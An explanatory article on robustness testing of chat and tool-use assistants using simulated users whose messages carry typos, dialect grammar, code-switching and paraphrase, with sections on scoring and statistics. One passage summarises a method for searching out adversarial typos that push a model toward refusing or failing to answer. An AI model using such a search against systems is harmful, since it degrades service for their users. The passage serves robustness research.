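# Testing conversational assistants with typos, dialect, mixed languages and paraphrase in simulated user messages

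## How a simulated user is made to write imperfectly

Companies that build conversational assistants often test them without people. A language model, which researchers call a simulated user, writes the customer's messages, the assistant answers, and at the end a program checks whether the customer got what they came for.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated chats with real ones and found that simulated users mostly write more tidily than people do. An assistant tested only on tidy English may do worse with a customer who dictates or types on a phone in a hurry. Researchers therefore deliberately add misspellings, reword the request, put it into the grammar of a dialect, mix in a second language, or imitate speech recognition errors. A controlled change of this kind is called a perturbation, and it should not alter what the user is asking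 for. Testers compare the altered message with the original, which is called the clean message.

Researchers were testing language systems with typos before chat assistants existed. In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk reported that misspellings, whether generated by a program or made by people, break neural translation systems. CheckList, a suite of behavioural tests that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, included invariance tests, which a model passes if its output stays the same after the tester adds a typo. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, count both as forerunners of their work but complain that researchers in this tradition mostly chose edits to probe a model, not to reproduce what users do. Those tests also used fixed texts, whereas in a conversation the user has to answer the assistant's questions, which causes much of the difficulty in the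 newer tests.

### The test loop in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a test that several later ones extend. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and has two settings, an online shop and an airline. The shop is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent under test is a language model with a written store policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It uses a tool by making a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and argument values. For a return, the values are the order number, the items and the payment method.

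Before the conversation starts, the simulated user receives a scenario that the agent never sees. In one scenario, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief. The simulated user writes an opening message based on the scenario, and the agent then either replies or makes a tool call. The simulated user sees only the replies. The conversation ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker or the agent has used its 30 actions.

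Then a program compares the final database with the one the task's author worked out in advance. For Mei Davis, the only correct change is a single return with the right order, item and credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for the two sums she asked about. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This scoring only works if each scenario allows exactly one outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity.

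Scoring by the final database works well for altered messages because Mei Davis's spelling doesn't change what the correct database is, and nobody has to judge the agent's prose. This method misses some faults. For example, an agent that submits the return without asking her to confirm has broken the store policy but can still score 1.

The simulated user's messages vary from run to run because the program samples them at random. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. With c successes in n runs, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Six successes in eight runs give 0.75 for k = 1 and 15/28, about 0.54, for k = 2. The best agent they tested, which used the since-superseded gpt-4o, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but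 its pass^8 was below 25%.

A clean run and a misspelled run of the same task can easily end differently for reasons unrelated to spelling. Testers therefore need many tasks, preferably with several runs of each. They can then measure the paired difference, which is the change in success between the clean and altered versions of the same task, averaged over tasks.

The simulated user's own mistakes can also spoil a test. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator and attributed 2 to 4% of the failures to the simulator. In Sierra's *τ²-bench*, the successor to their benchmark, the simulated customer also has tools and must, for instance, restart a phone. It came with an audit of the older shop and airline simulators, which found missing constraints and conversations that the simulated user had ended too early.

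### One request in six versions

In this invented example, Nadia Brandt wants to return a desk lamp she bought under order W5038416 and have the refund sent to the credit card she paid with. The database should end up with one new return, for that lamp, order and card.

| Version | Message | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Hi, this is Nadia Brandt. I want to return the desk lamp from order W5038416. The switch is broken and nobody has answered my emails. | Nothing |
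| Typos | Hi, this is Nadia Brandt. I wnat to retrun the desk lamp from order W5038416. The swtich is brokn and nobody has answerd my emails. | Five of 25 words carry an error |
| Reworded | Good afternoon, Nadia Brandt here. The switch on the desk lamp I bought under order W5038416 does not work and my emails have had no reply, so I would like to send the lamp back. | Wording, order of the points, a more formal register |
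| African American English | Hi, this is Nadia Brandt. I want to return the desk lamp from order W5038416. The switch broken and ain't nobody answered my emails. | Two regular features of the dialect's grammar; neither is a mistake |
| Spanish and English | Hola, this is Nadia Brandt. Quiero devolver la desk lamp from order W5038416. The switch is broken y nadie ha contestado mis emails. | The language switches within sentences |
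| Faulty speech transcript | hi this is nadia brand uh i want to return the desk clamp from order w 503 8460 the switch is broken and nobody has answered my emails | A filler, no punctuation, and wrong words for the name, the item and the number |

The dose is the share of words with an error, here 20% for the typos. The name and the order number are protected values, which every version has to preserve because the correct tool call depends on them. All versions do so except the transcript, where "sixteen" has become "sixty" and the agent would look up the wrong order. Testers have to check separately whether such a message still makes the same request.

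### Instructing the simulator to make mistakes

The easiest method is to add a few lines to the simulated user's instructions. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) train assistants with simulated users, including one persona that types fast and carelessly. They instruct the model to misspell roughly one word in five by swapping, dropping or doubling letters, to skip punctuation, and never to correct itself. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses a longer profile of the user's writing style, which covers spelling, grammatical errors, punctuation, vocabulary and formality.

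Instructions change the whole message, including word choice and tone, and the model follows them in every turn. A persona that drops words and shortens sentences changes much more than the spelling, so a lower success rate can't be attributed to typos. Suh and colleagues also tell the model, in their default persona, that real users might misspell words, give incorrect dates or provide wrong information. Real users may do this, but if Nadia Brandt gives the wrong order number and sticks to it, the agent can no longer reach the correct database, and the test no longer measures the effect of wording.

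The number of errors a simulated user makes is also hard to set. Liu and colleagues gave three models the same bare persona, "a human user", and counted errors with a rule-based grammar checker. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored about 2, GPT-5.2 scored 9.9, and real users scored 9.2. GPT-5.2's score fell to 6.5 when its persona fitted the task.

Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, tested whether instructions can control how often a model writes speech fillers such as "um" and "uh", but did not test typos. At 299 points in recorded calls, they had three models write the customer's next reply, with instructions to include fillers occasionally, in roughly half of the sentences, or in most of them. Across these three settings, gpt-4o-mini produced 19, 33 and 35 fillers per 1,000 words, and gpt-5 produced 25, 75 and 74. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview used clearly more fillers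 at the highest setting than at the middle one, rising from 64 to 75. gpt-4o-mini also put nearly two thirds of its fillers on the first word of the turn and wrote the rest of the sentence fluently.

They also tried the instructions from *τ-Voice* (2026), a spoken version of the τ-bench test, which call for fillers in one place and forbid them in another. The simulated user produced only about 12 fillers per 1,000 words. Removing the line that forbids fillers hardly changed the rate, so the contradiction does not explain why it was low.

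### Editing each message after the simulator has written it

Wang and colleagues propose instead leaving the simulated user unchanged and running a small program on each finished message. At each gap between words, the program makes an insertion with a fixed probability, 20% at the highest setting. It skips any gap next to a word with a digit or an @ sign. Half of the insertions are fillers, 30% are repetitions ("I- I need") and the rest are pauses. Nadia Brandt's clean message would get four or five insertions.

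With the rule, the filler rate rises steadily with the setting, giving 28, 47, 65 and 84 fillers per 1,000 words at four evenly spaced levels, with 11 to 16% of them on the first word. The rate is also the same whichever model plays the customer. Dialpad employees were testing their own rule, and they didn't compare it or prompting with recordings of real callers, so the results show that the rule controls the filler rate but not whether the fillers are realistic. They also didn't measure how the fillers affect the agent. They did find that models prompted to add fillers don't hit the requested rate, and it would be surprising if models were much better at hitting a requested rate of misspellings.

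The program takes its random seed from the text of the message, so the same sentence always gets the same insertions and a replay is exact. Two live conversations can still differ, because the simulated user may phrase a message differently or the agent may ask something else.

The edit happens just before speech synthesis, and the simulated user's own record of the conversation keeps the unedited text. If the record included the errors, the model would process them again at every turn and might start to copy them. The drawback is that the record no longer matches what the agent received. If the agent asks what "swtich" means, the simulated user has to answer a question about a word that isn't in its record.

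A safeguard that protects only digits isn't enough for a program that adds misspellings. Inserting a filler next to "Brandt" does little harm, but a misspelling program could turn the name into "Bradnt". Testers can avoid this by protecting the values listed in the hidden scenario.

A language model can also do the editing. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) starts with τ-bench's cooperative customer and, to get extremely brief messages, has a model rewrite each one in the style of five randomly chosen examples from real chats. This brings the style closer to that of real users, but the tester again can't set exactly how much imperfection is added. In voice tests, the editing step can alter the audio. τ-Voice mixes in traffic noise or barking dogs and then degrades the result to telephone quality. *EVA-Bench* (2026) does much the same, and it alters only the simulated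 user's side, with no special configuration for the agent. That rule is worth copying in text tests, because warning the agent about typos changes the agent being tested.

### Rewriting the messages in advance

The last option is to alter a fixed set of messages once and give every model the same stored text. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with 199 single requests from five existing tool-use tests. For the typo version, they told a model to add two to four realistic errors without changing numbers, dates, proper nouns or technical terms. They had to use the older gpt-4o-mini because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them.

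Even so, the model didn't keep to the instructions. It put five errors in a request for a landscape architect in Portland ("Fidn a Lndscape Architect who is experinced 5 yers..."). In a hospital booking, it changed names to "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", which the prompt forbade. A fixed count also affects short messages more than long ones. Four errors in a nine-word question about the meaning of "hello" amount to 44% of the words, but they would be a small share of a long message.

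A stored set at least lets someone find and repair such cases before the test. Zhou and colleagues found "Jonh" by having another model audit 50 of the typo pairs.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem for typing errors by using rules. Their program makes an exact number of edits in a fixed share of the words, uses the question's identifier as its random seed, and leaves numbers untouched. They then score each altered question against its own clean version. This is about as controlled as such a test gets, but some noise remains. When they scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, only because of small irregularities in how the hardware batches its calculations.

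A fixed set of messages can't respond to the agent's questions. Given the faulty transcript, a good agent would tell Nadia Brandt that it can't find order W5038460 and ask her to repeat the number. A simulated user can then give the right number, and the task may still succeed. In a single-turn test, the agent's question counts as a failure or, at best, goes unanswered. Testers can't write the later messages in advance because they don't know what the agent will ask.

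In one variant, Suh and colleagues take the opening message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and have the model write every user message after that. The assistant therefore sees a real person's spelling only in the first message.

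## When an altered message still makes the same request

Testers can attribute a drop in success to wording only if the altered message still makes the same request. If an alteration changes "lamp" to "clamp", an agent that looks for a clamp hasn't failed at reading typos.

Researchers define "the same request" in slightly different ways. Hu and colleagues ask whether a reader can recover the original intent, using context if necessary. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), who test email assistants with reworded requests in *Lost in the Request*, treat two questions as the same if they have the same correct answers. Every version of a request must keep the same information or action wanted, evidence for it, names, numbers, dates and expected outcome. If an agent edits a database, the same final database must therefore be correct for both the original and the altered request.

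Comparing answers is a stricter test than comparing tool calls. In the AgentRobustBench data, a model reworded "What day is it today?" as "What is the date today?", and a judge model gave the pair full marks because both questions need the same calendar tool. But "Wednesday" correctly answers only the original question. The rewording is harmless if the test scores only the tool call, but not if it scores the reply, because the agent has received a different question.

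### Hard cases

Most readers would take "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith" in AgentRobustBench's hospital booking for misspellings of John and Dr. Smith, but the agent has to put a name into its tool call. The answer key still holds the original spelling, so an agent gets credit for silently correcting the names but not for copying them as written. In a real hospital, silent correction isn't clearly better. Some patients do have unusually spelled names, so it is sensible for the agent to ask which spelling is right.

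The judge model in the audit by Zhou and colleagues gave this pair 3 out of 5, the score for an unchanged intent with an ambiguous parameter. That ambiguity is reason enough to discard the pair from a test that compares tool calls word by word. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their alterations preserve intent, because the typo pairs averaged 4.94 and none scored 2 or lower. At a rate of one damaged pair in 50, the full set of 199 would contain about four, but the sample is too small to rule out twenty.

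A typo can also produce another real word. "Please do not cancel my order" and "Please do now cancel my order" differ by one letter and both pass a spellcheck, but they are opposite requests. Context often makes the intended word clear. In one of Hu and colleagues' altered maths problems, Miguel uses two pads of paper "a weak", which nobody would misread. Their program replaces at most three words per question with words that sound alike, and it leaves number words alone, so "two" cannot become "to". A tester could also discard every edit that spells a dictionary word, but the test would then omit a mistake that people really make.

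Negation is difficult because readers may interpret it differently. In Nadia Brandt's message in African American English, "ain't nobody answered my emails" means that nobody answered. Someone who applies the schoolbook rule that two negatives cancel out would conclude that somebody did. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* that people may misread such sentences too, so human answers aren't automatically a reliable standard. Brandt's request about the lamp is the same whether or not anyone answered her emails. But if a customer writes "I don't want no replacement", the agent has to understand the negation to know what the customer wants. The reader in Hu and colleagues' definition therefore has to be someone who knows the dialect.

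Shortening a message causes the most trouble. Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer, wants both a return and an exchange, or whichever saves more money if she can't have both. A model asked to make her message brief might write "Return the bottle and exchange the bed and chair for the cheapest ones." That reads well and contains every item, but it leaves out the condition, so the agent can't know which to do if only one is possible.

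Hu and colleagues measured how often rewriting a question changes its meaning. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite test questions in several spoken styles, then used a judge model to check whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. The judge accepted 94% of the questions rewritten in the style of a prepared talk, but only 73% of those compressed into brief textbook form. Compression lowered accuracy by 24.1% relative to the clean questions across five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all answering single questions. The loss was 14.9% on the questions the judge accepted, so more than a third of the apparent effect disappears when the rejected questions are removed.

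### Protecting values and checking the rewrites

The simplest safeguard is masking. Before a program rewrites Nadia Brandt's message, it replaces the order number with a placeholder, and afterwards it puts the number back. Chen and colleagues do this with usernames, addresses, times and event names when they convert requests into dialect grammar, so these values stay unchanged.

Masking keeps the answer key valid, but it prevents a test from measuring how an agent handles errors in the masked values. Customers do misspell their own street or mistype an order number, and these errors probably have the worst consequences. Testing them requires a separate set of tasks in which asking the customer to confirm counts as correct.

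When a language model does the rewriting, a program can check that the protected values are still there. Chen and colleagues reject a rewrite if it is empty, identical to the original, or missing any number or protected value. If some other capitalised word is missing, they only flag the rewrite, because it may legitimately refer to a person differently. A rewrite that misspelled "John" as "Jonh" would therefore be flagged but not rejected, unless the tester had listed the name as protected. A number check would also miss a rewrite that changed "Exchange my size 9 shoes for size 10" to "Exchange my size 10 shoes for size 9", because both contain the same numbers.

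To catch changes of this kind, Chen and colleagues use gpt-5.4 to compare each rewrite with its original. They instruct it to ignore tone, politeness and length and to decide only whether both are requests for exactly the same information. If a rewrite fails, the rewriting model tries again, but for some requests no attempt succeeds. In WorkBench, a set of office tasks, only 64 of 90 email tasks have an accepted version in which the user hints at the request instead of stating it. The measured effect of hinting therefore applies only to those 64 tasks, which may well be easier to hint at than the rest.

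A rewrite can also change too little, which would make an agent look more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues have the judge confirm that the rewrite shows the intended style, and for a dialect they require at least two of its documented features.

Models make mistakes when they judge whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In Hu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B judged the rewrites, most of which it had also produced. The researchers read 20 maths questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in clean form but wrongly in a conversational rewrite. The judge had accepted all 20 rewrites, but three had changed the meaning. Rewrites that change the meaning are overrepresented among failures, so the judge's overall error rate is probably lower than 15%. Still, those three failures don't show a weakness in the tested model.

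Keeping only the accepted rewrites can also distort the sample. In one of Hu and colleagues' controls, a program only moved the question in front of the facts. This lowered accuracy by 3.0% on all questions but by 23.3% on those the judge accepted. Moving a sentence can hardly explain the gap, so the judge most likely accepted an unusual selection of questions. Publishing the result both with and without the filter is safer.

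Human audits are the check on the judge. Two of the email study's researchers independently read 120 rewrites, 20 in each of six styles, and answered the judge's questions themselves. They agreed every time on whether the request had stayed the same, for a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1.00, and they agreed on 82.5% of the judgments about style. These results are reassuring about the six styles, but both readers had helped design the test, and the sample contained no dialect versions, where an outsider's reading is least reliable.

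The checks above examine the text, whereas plain rewrites test whether rewriting by itself changes the results. Chen and colleagues had a model reword every request in four unremarkable styles (direct, concise, calm and grammatical). If success also fell with these versions, a drop with the angry version, for example, couldn't be attributed to anger. With gpt-5.6-terra as the assistant, they compared the four versions with the original requests on three tests. Eleven of the twelve differences were between -4.8 and +4.1 points, and none of these was statistically significant. The exception was the concise version on ToolTalk, a test of multi-turn tool use, which lowered success by 9.0 points. They suggest that a request that is already terse can't be shortened without harm. The plain versions are slightly too mild as controls, because the model wrote each one in a single attempt, whereas for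 the marked styles it wrote six candidates and a program picked one with an unusual opening.

Hu and colleagues also use a control that changes what is asked. They relabel the options in multiple-choice questions, so that the right answer moves from A to C, for example. A model that ignored the wording would look robust to typos, but it would fail this control by giving the old letter. Accuracy changed by only +0.6%, so the models were following the new labels.

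### When the scoring rejects a correct answer

Even if a rewritten message makes the same request, the scoring may mark a correct action as wrong. One AgentRobustBench task asks the agent to add a calendar entry, and the answer key requires the content "Lunch with friends" at "Restaurant X". If a rewrite had the user ask for "a midday meal with some friends", an agent that copied this phrase into the calendar would do what the user wanted, but the entry would not match the key.

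AgentRobustBench uses programs rather than a model to score answers. For the part of the data that contains this task, the programs ignore capitalization and number format but otherwise compare the values as written. WorkBench compares the final state of the database, and there too one wrong argument fails the whole task. Such scoring works for order numbers, which can be written only one way, but it can reject correct titles, subject lines, reasons for a return and search terms because they can be worded differently. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested reworded requests. Zhou and colleagues report that mismatched argument values caused many of the errors it found, but some of those mismatches may be faults of the scoring.

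Testers can treat any phrase that ends up in an argument as a protected value, as Chen and colleagues do with event names. They can also store several acceptable wordings, or have a person read the failures where only a free-text argument differs. Without one of these steps, a paraphrase test partly measures how literally the agent copies the user's wording.

### Comparing the same tasks

Once the messages and the scoring are in order, the effect of an alteration is the paired difference. If cᵢ is 1 when the agent succeeds at task i with the clean message and 0 when it fails, and aᵢ is the same for the altered message, then over N tasks

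paired difference = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)

Each task scores -1 if the agent succeeded only with the original message, +1 if it succeeded only with the altered message, and 0 if the outcome was the same for both. The result is the average of these scores.

Testing clean and altered messages on the same tasks keeps differences in task difficulty out of the comparison. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks. If a tester uses clean messages for 200 tasks and altered messages for 200 others, chance alone would typically shift the difference in success rates by 4.6 percentage points. If the tester uses the same 200 tasks for both and 15 outcomes flip at random, the typical shift is 1.9 points.

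Hu, Chen, Pan and their colleagues all use McNemar's test to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. The test ignores tasks with the same outcome in both versions, because they give no evidence of a change. If the alteration had no effect, each remaining task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test gives the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 20 losses and 7 gains it is about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For 8 losses and 7 gains it is 1, because 15 tasks can't split more evenly. Hu and colleagues use a slightly less cautious variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

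McNemar's test requires one yes-or-no outcome for each version of a task. If the tester runs each task several times, which is advisable because agents vary from run to run, the outcome is a fraction and the tester uses the paired bootstrap instead. Chen and colleagues run each agent task three times per version, average the results and take the difference between versions for each task. A program then draws the same number of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and computes their mean difference. It does this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these means shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. The sample size is the number of tasks, so running 90 tasks three times gives a sample of 90, not 270.

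Studies of this kind run many tests at once. The email study's main results include 42 comparisons, and by chance alone about two would have p-values below the usual 5% threshold. Sixteen did, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but any single result just below the threshold deserves some doubt. Hu and colleagues correct for the number of tests, while the email study's main table gives uncorrected values.

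### Reruns and the drop among clean successes

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the alteration. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed, even though they had set the models to always choose the most probable next word. A rate of changed answers below this noise floor is not evidence that an alteration had any effect. In a conversation, the agent and the simulated user usually both choose their words by random sampling, so the noise floor is bound to be higher. Testers should therefore run the clean messages twice and treat the second run as a separate condition.

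In an invented example with the same noise floor, an agent gets 140 of 200 items right, and the tester then reruns the same messages unaltered.

| | Right on the rerun | Wrong on the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Wrong at first | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Total | 139 | 61 | 200 |

Fifteen of the 200 outcomes flipped (7.5%), 8 from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. The net change is a loss of one item, or 0.5 points, which nobody would take for an effect. But a tester who looks only at the 140 items the agent first got right sees a loss of 8, or 5.7%, even though nothing was altered.

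This happens because some of the 140 successes were lucky. An item answered correctly at first can only stay right or become wrong, and the tester doesn't count the seven gains among the other 60 items. The tester also divides by 140 instead of 200, which makes even a real loss look larger. Papers that report drops only on items answered correctly in clean form therefore overstate the effect.

Pan and colleagues converted exam questions into the grammar of several English dialects and measured the drop in accuracy both on all questions and on only those a model had answered correctly in standard American English. The two results can differ widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard American English and Singaporean English, but its accuracy on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English fell by 21.6 points.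 In African American English, its overall accuracy rose by 0.1 points, while its accuracy on those questions fell by 15.6 points. Gemma 2B must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so many of its original correct answers were probably luck.

Pan and colleagues emphasise the larger figures because they see a clear gap in service when a model can answer a question in standard English but not in a dialect. However, one correct answer from a model that scores 34.1% on such a test is little proof that it can answer the question. Dialect does make a difference elsewhere in the study. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points in Singaporean English over all altered questions and 7.7 among those it had answered correctly in standard English. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the dialect's effect.

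To look only at tasks the agent can do, a tester can fairly select them with one clean run, then compare the altered run with a second clean run. If the agent in the example failed 20 of the 140 selected items when the messages were altered, the raw loss would be 14.3%. The second clean run lost 5.7%, so the alteration would account for the remaining 8.6 points.

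## Misspellings and typing errors

A program that adds typos to a message needs rules for what counts as a typo. HIVE, the test suite that Hu and colleagues built, bases its rules on the mistakes typists' fingers make. The table illustrates HIVE's six kinds of error, using Nadia Brandt's desk lamp as the example. The last column shows how much each kind lowered accuracy, on average, in a test of five small models.

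| Error | What the hand does | Edit | "desk lamp" becomes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | A finger lands one key off | Replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | desk lanp | 5.0% |
| Transposition | Two fingers strike in the wrong order | Swap two adjacent letters | desk lmap | 2.8% |
| Extra key | A thumb presses two keys at once | Insert a neighbouring letter beside the intended one | desk lamnp | 2.1% |
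| Doubled letter | A finger holds a key too long | Repeat a letter | desk lammp | 1.4% |
| Missed space | The thumb doesn't fully press the space bar | Delete a space | desklamp | 0.9% |
| Random letter | Nothing (this is a control) | Replace a letter with any other | desk lacp | 5.9% |

Each of these errors has a Damerau-Levenshtein distance of 1 from the original. This distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one text into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character or swaps two adjacent ones. "Lmap" is at distance 1 from "lamp", and "lmapp" is at distance 2 because it also needs an insertion. The older Levenshtein distance doesn't include swaps, so "lmap" is at distance 2. A tester can keep the distance per word constant while varying the kind of error.

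### Typos chosen to do damage

The loss also depends on how the typos are chosen. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the most harmful ones. Their program computes which words in a question most influence the model's output and makes a batch of random typos in those words. It keeps the typo that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", then repeats the search on the altered question. This requires access to the model's internals.

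Four typos chosen by this search lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 43.7% to 27.1%, while four random typos lowered it only to 39.2%. For Gemma-7B, the chosen typos lowered accuracy from 39.9% to 29.8%, and random ones left it almost unchanged at 40.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from choosing the typos that did the most harm. Ordinary users don't choose their typos this way, so the results for chosen typos show what a hostile user could achieve and greatly overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors.

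Gan and colleagues also tested the leading models of the time on the typos they had found with Mistral-7B. On 100 arithmetic problems with eight typos each, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. They concluded that typos have a negligible influence on a model that understands text about as well as people do. But GPT-4's seven-point drop is not negligible, and a search against GPT-4 itself might have found typos that lowered its accuracy further.

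### Random errors in small open models

Hu and colleagues placed their errors at random, leaving numbers, answer options and program code unaltered. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4 on six benchmarks. Three contain school arithmetic: GSM8K, a version of it with new names and numbers, and a newly written set in the same style. The others are Python programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used 164 programming tasks and 200 questions from each of the other benchmarks, and ran everything with five random seeds.

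The losses in the table are relative. A loss of 5.0% for neighbouring keys means that accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks, fell to about 95% of its clean level, a drop of 3.1 percentage points. The six typing errors caused an average loss of 3.0%, compared with 9.7% for questions rewritten as transcripts of speech. On a single benchmark, the change typically varied by two to four points between models and seeds, so a one-point loss for one model would be weak evidence of a real effect.

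Replacing a letter with a random one lowered the score by about half a point more than replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard. The difference is statistically significant but small, and its cause is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suggest that the standard English keyboard separates letters that often occur together, so hitting a neighbouring key rarely produces a plausible alternative. The difference is clearer between the two errors that replace a letter and the other four, which keep every original letter and lowered the score less.

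To test how accuracy changes as errors become more frequent, the researchers altered between 6% and 100% of the words, making one to three edits in each. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. In Nadia Brandt's 25-word message, 12% would be three misspelled words. When every word contained an error, accuracy on GSM8K was 30 to 40 points lower.

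The distribution of the edits also matters. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits is similar (60 and 50 per 100 words). A reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter from its context, but three edits may make the word unrecognisable. Testers should therefore report the number of edits per word as well as the share of altered words.

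All of these were single questions, and the losses in a conversation could be smaller or larger.

### Broken tokens

Before a language model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. "Lamp" is probably a single token. "Lanp" probably isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces such as "l" and "anp", which rarely appear in sentences about lamps in the model's training data.

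Hu and colleagues measured the share of the clean question's tokens that remained after an alteration and the share of the altered question's tokens that were new. If each word in "return the desk lamp" is one token, "return the desk lanp" keeps three of the four. Across 18 kinds of alteration, the share of remaining tokens correlated with the change in accuracy at r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For the share of new tokens, the correlation was only -0.28. They conclude that losing the original tokens harms a model's performance and that adding tokens does little harm.

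The correlation does not prove that lost tokens cause the errors. Only six of the 18 alterations are typing errors, and most of the others imitate speech. Compressing a question into brief textbook form removed nearly half of its original tokens and lowered scores by 15.3 points, but it also reordered the question and sometimes changed its meaning. Without this case the correlation rises to 0.82, but the other rewrites also change more than the tokens. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Adding fillers preserved 94.7% of the original tokens and lowered scores by 2.6 points, while dropping some articles and prepositions preserved 94.2% and caused no measurable drop.

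The letters themselves also seem to matter. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while transposing or doubling them lowered scores by only 2.4. Token loss alone can hardly explain this tenfold difference, because "lmap" is no more likely to be in the vocabulary than "lanp". But "lmap" still contains all the letters of "lamp", and the model can apparently use them.

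In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed how text was split into tokens without changing the text itself. For example, they split "probable", which the tokenizer would normally keep whole, into "prob" and "able". The open model OLMo-2 7B usually still treated the text as the same task, but its answers varied, and it could do worse on easy problems. A model can therefore still read a text that has lost its usual tokens.

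Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tried to separate the effect of broken-up words from that of longer prompts, since a misspelled word usually takes up more tokens. On 500 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% with clean text, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors, and 66.2% with clean text padded with neutral words to the same number of tokens as the misspelled version. They attribute the remaining two-point drop to broken-up words, but that is ten questions, and it is smaller than the 3.2-point drop from padding alone. Transposed letters broke up the words just as much, yet the model scored 68.2%.

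Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's internal representations of corrupted tokens in 100 misspelled questions with those of similar clean tokens. This raised accuracy from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the clean questions. Corrupted tokens therefore caused at least part of the loss of accuracy in this model.

### GPT-5.4 and other larger models

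Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, reading comprehension and two kinds of common-sense questions, with errors in 10% of the words. Without extended reasoning, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% with transpositions. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with neighbouring-key errors and to 81.8% with transpositions. Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect in the one small model they tested with reasoning, where it removed most of the loss from typing errors.

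A strong model losing nine points at this error rate is hard to reconcile with HIVE, where much smaller models showed no loss until about 12% of the words contained an error. Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses in small models than HIVE did. Neighbouring-key errors at a rate of only 5% lowered the average GSM8K accuracy of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from 68.6% to 61.9%.

One likely reason is that HIVE never alters a number, whereas Zhu and colleagues' definition of a typo makes no exception for numbers. On GSM8K, transpositions lowered the scores of all four small models by 7.5 to 14.3 points more than neighbouring-key errors did, but on yes-or-no questions about a text they lowered scores less than neighbouring-key errors. This is what one would expect if some swaps changed digits, since turning 48 sheets of paper into 84 makes a different maths problem.

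Two experiments in the same paper also gave different results for the same model, benchmark and dose. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18.0 points on GSM8K with neighbouring-key errors and 27.8 with transpositions. In the comparison of prompt lengths, it lost 5.2 points with neighbouring-key errors and 1.2 with transpositions. Something else must differ between the two experiments.

The GPT-5.4 results suggest that typos can still cause errors in a strong model, but they are a poor estimate of how much a customer's typos would reduce accuracy. A rerun that kept typos out of the numbers would be more informative. Larger models handle typos somewhat better. In a model with 70 billion parameters, transpositions still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13 points, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions remained stable.

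### Twelve languages and their keyboards

HIVE assumes an English keyboard, but neighbouring keys differ between layouts. On a French keyboard, "z" is next to "a", so "lamp" might become "lzmp". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that generates typing errors for 12 languages from their keyboard layouts.

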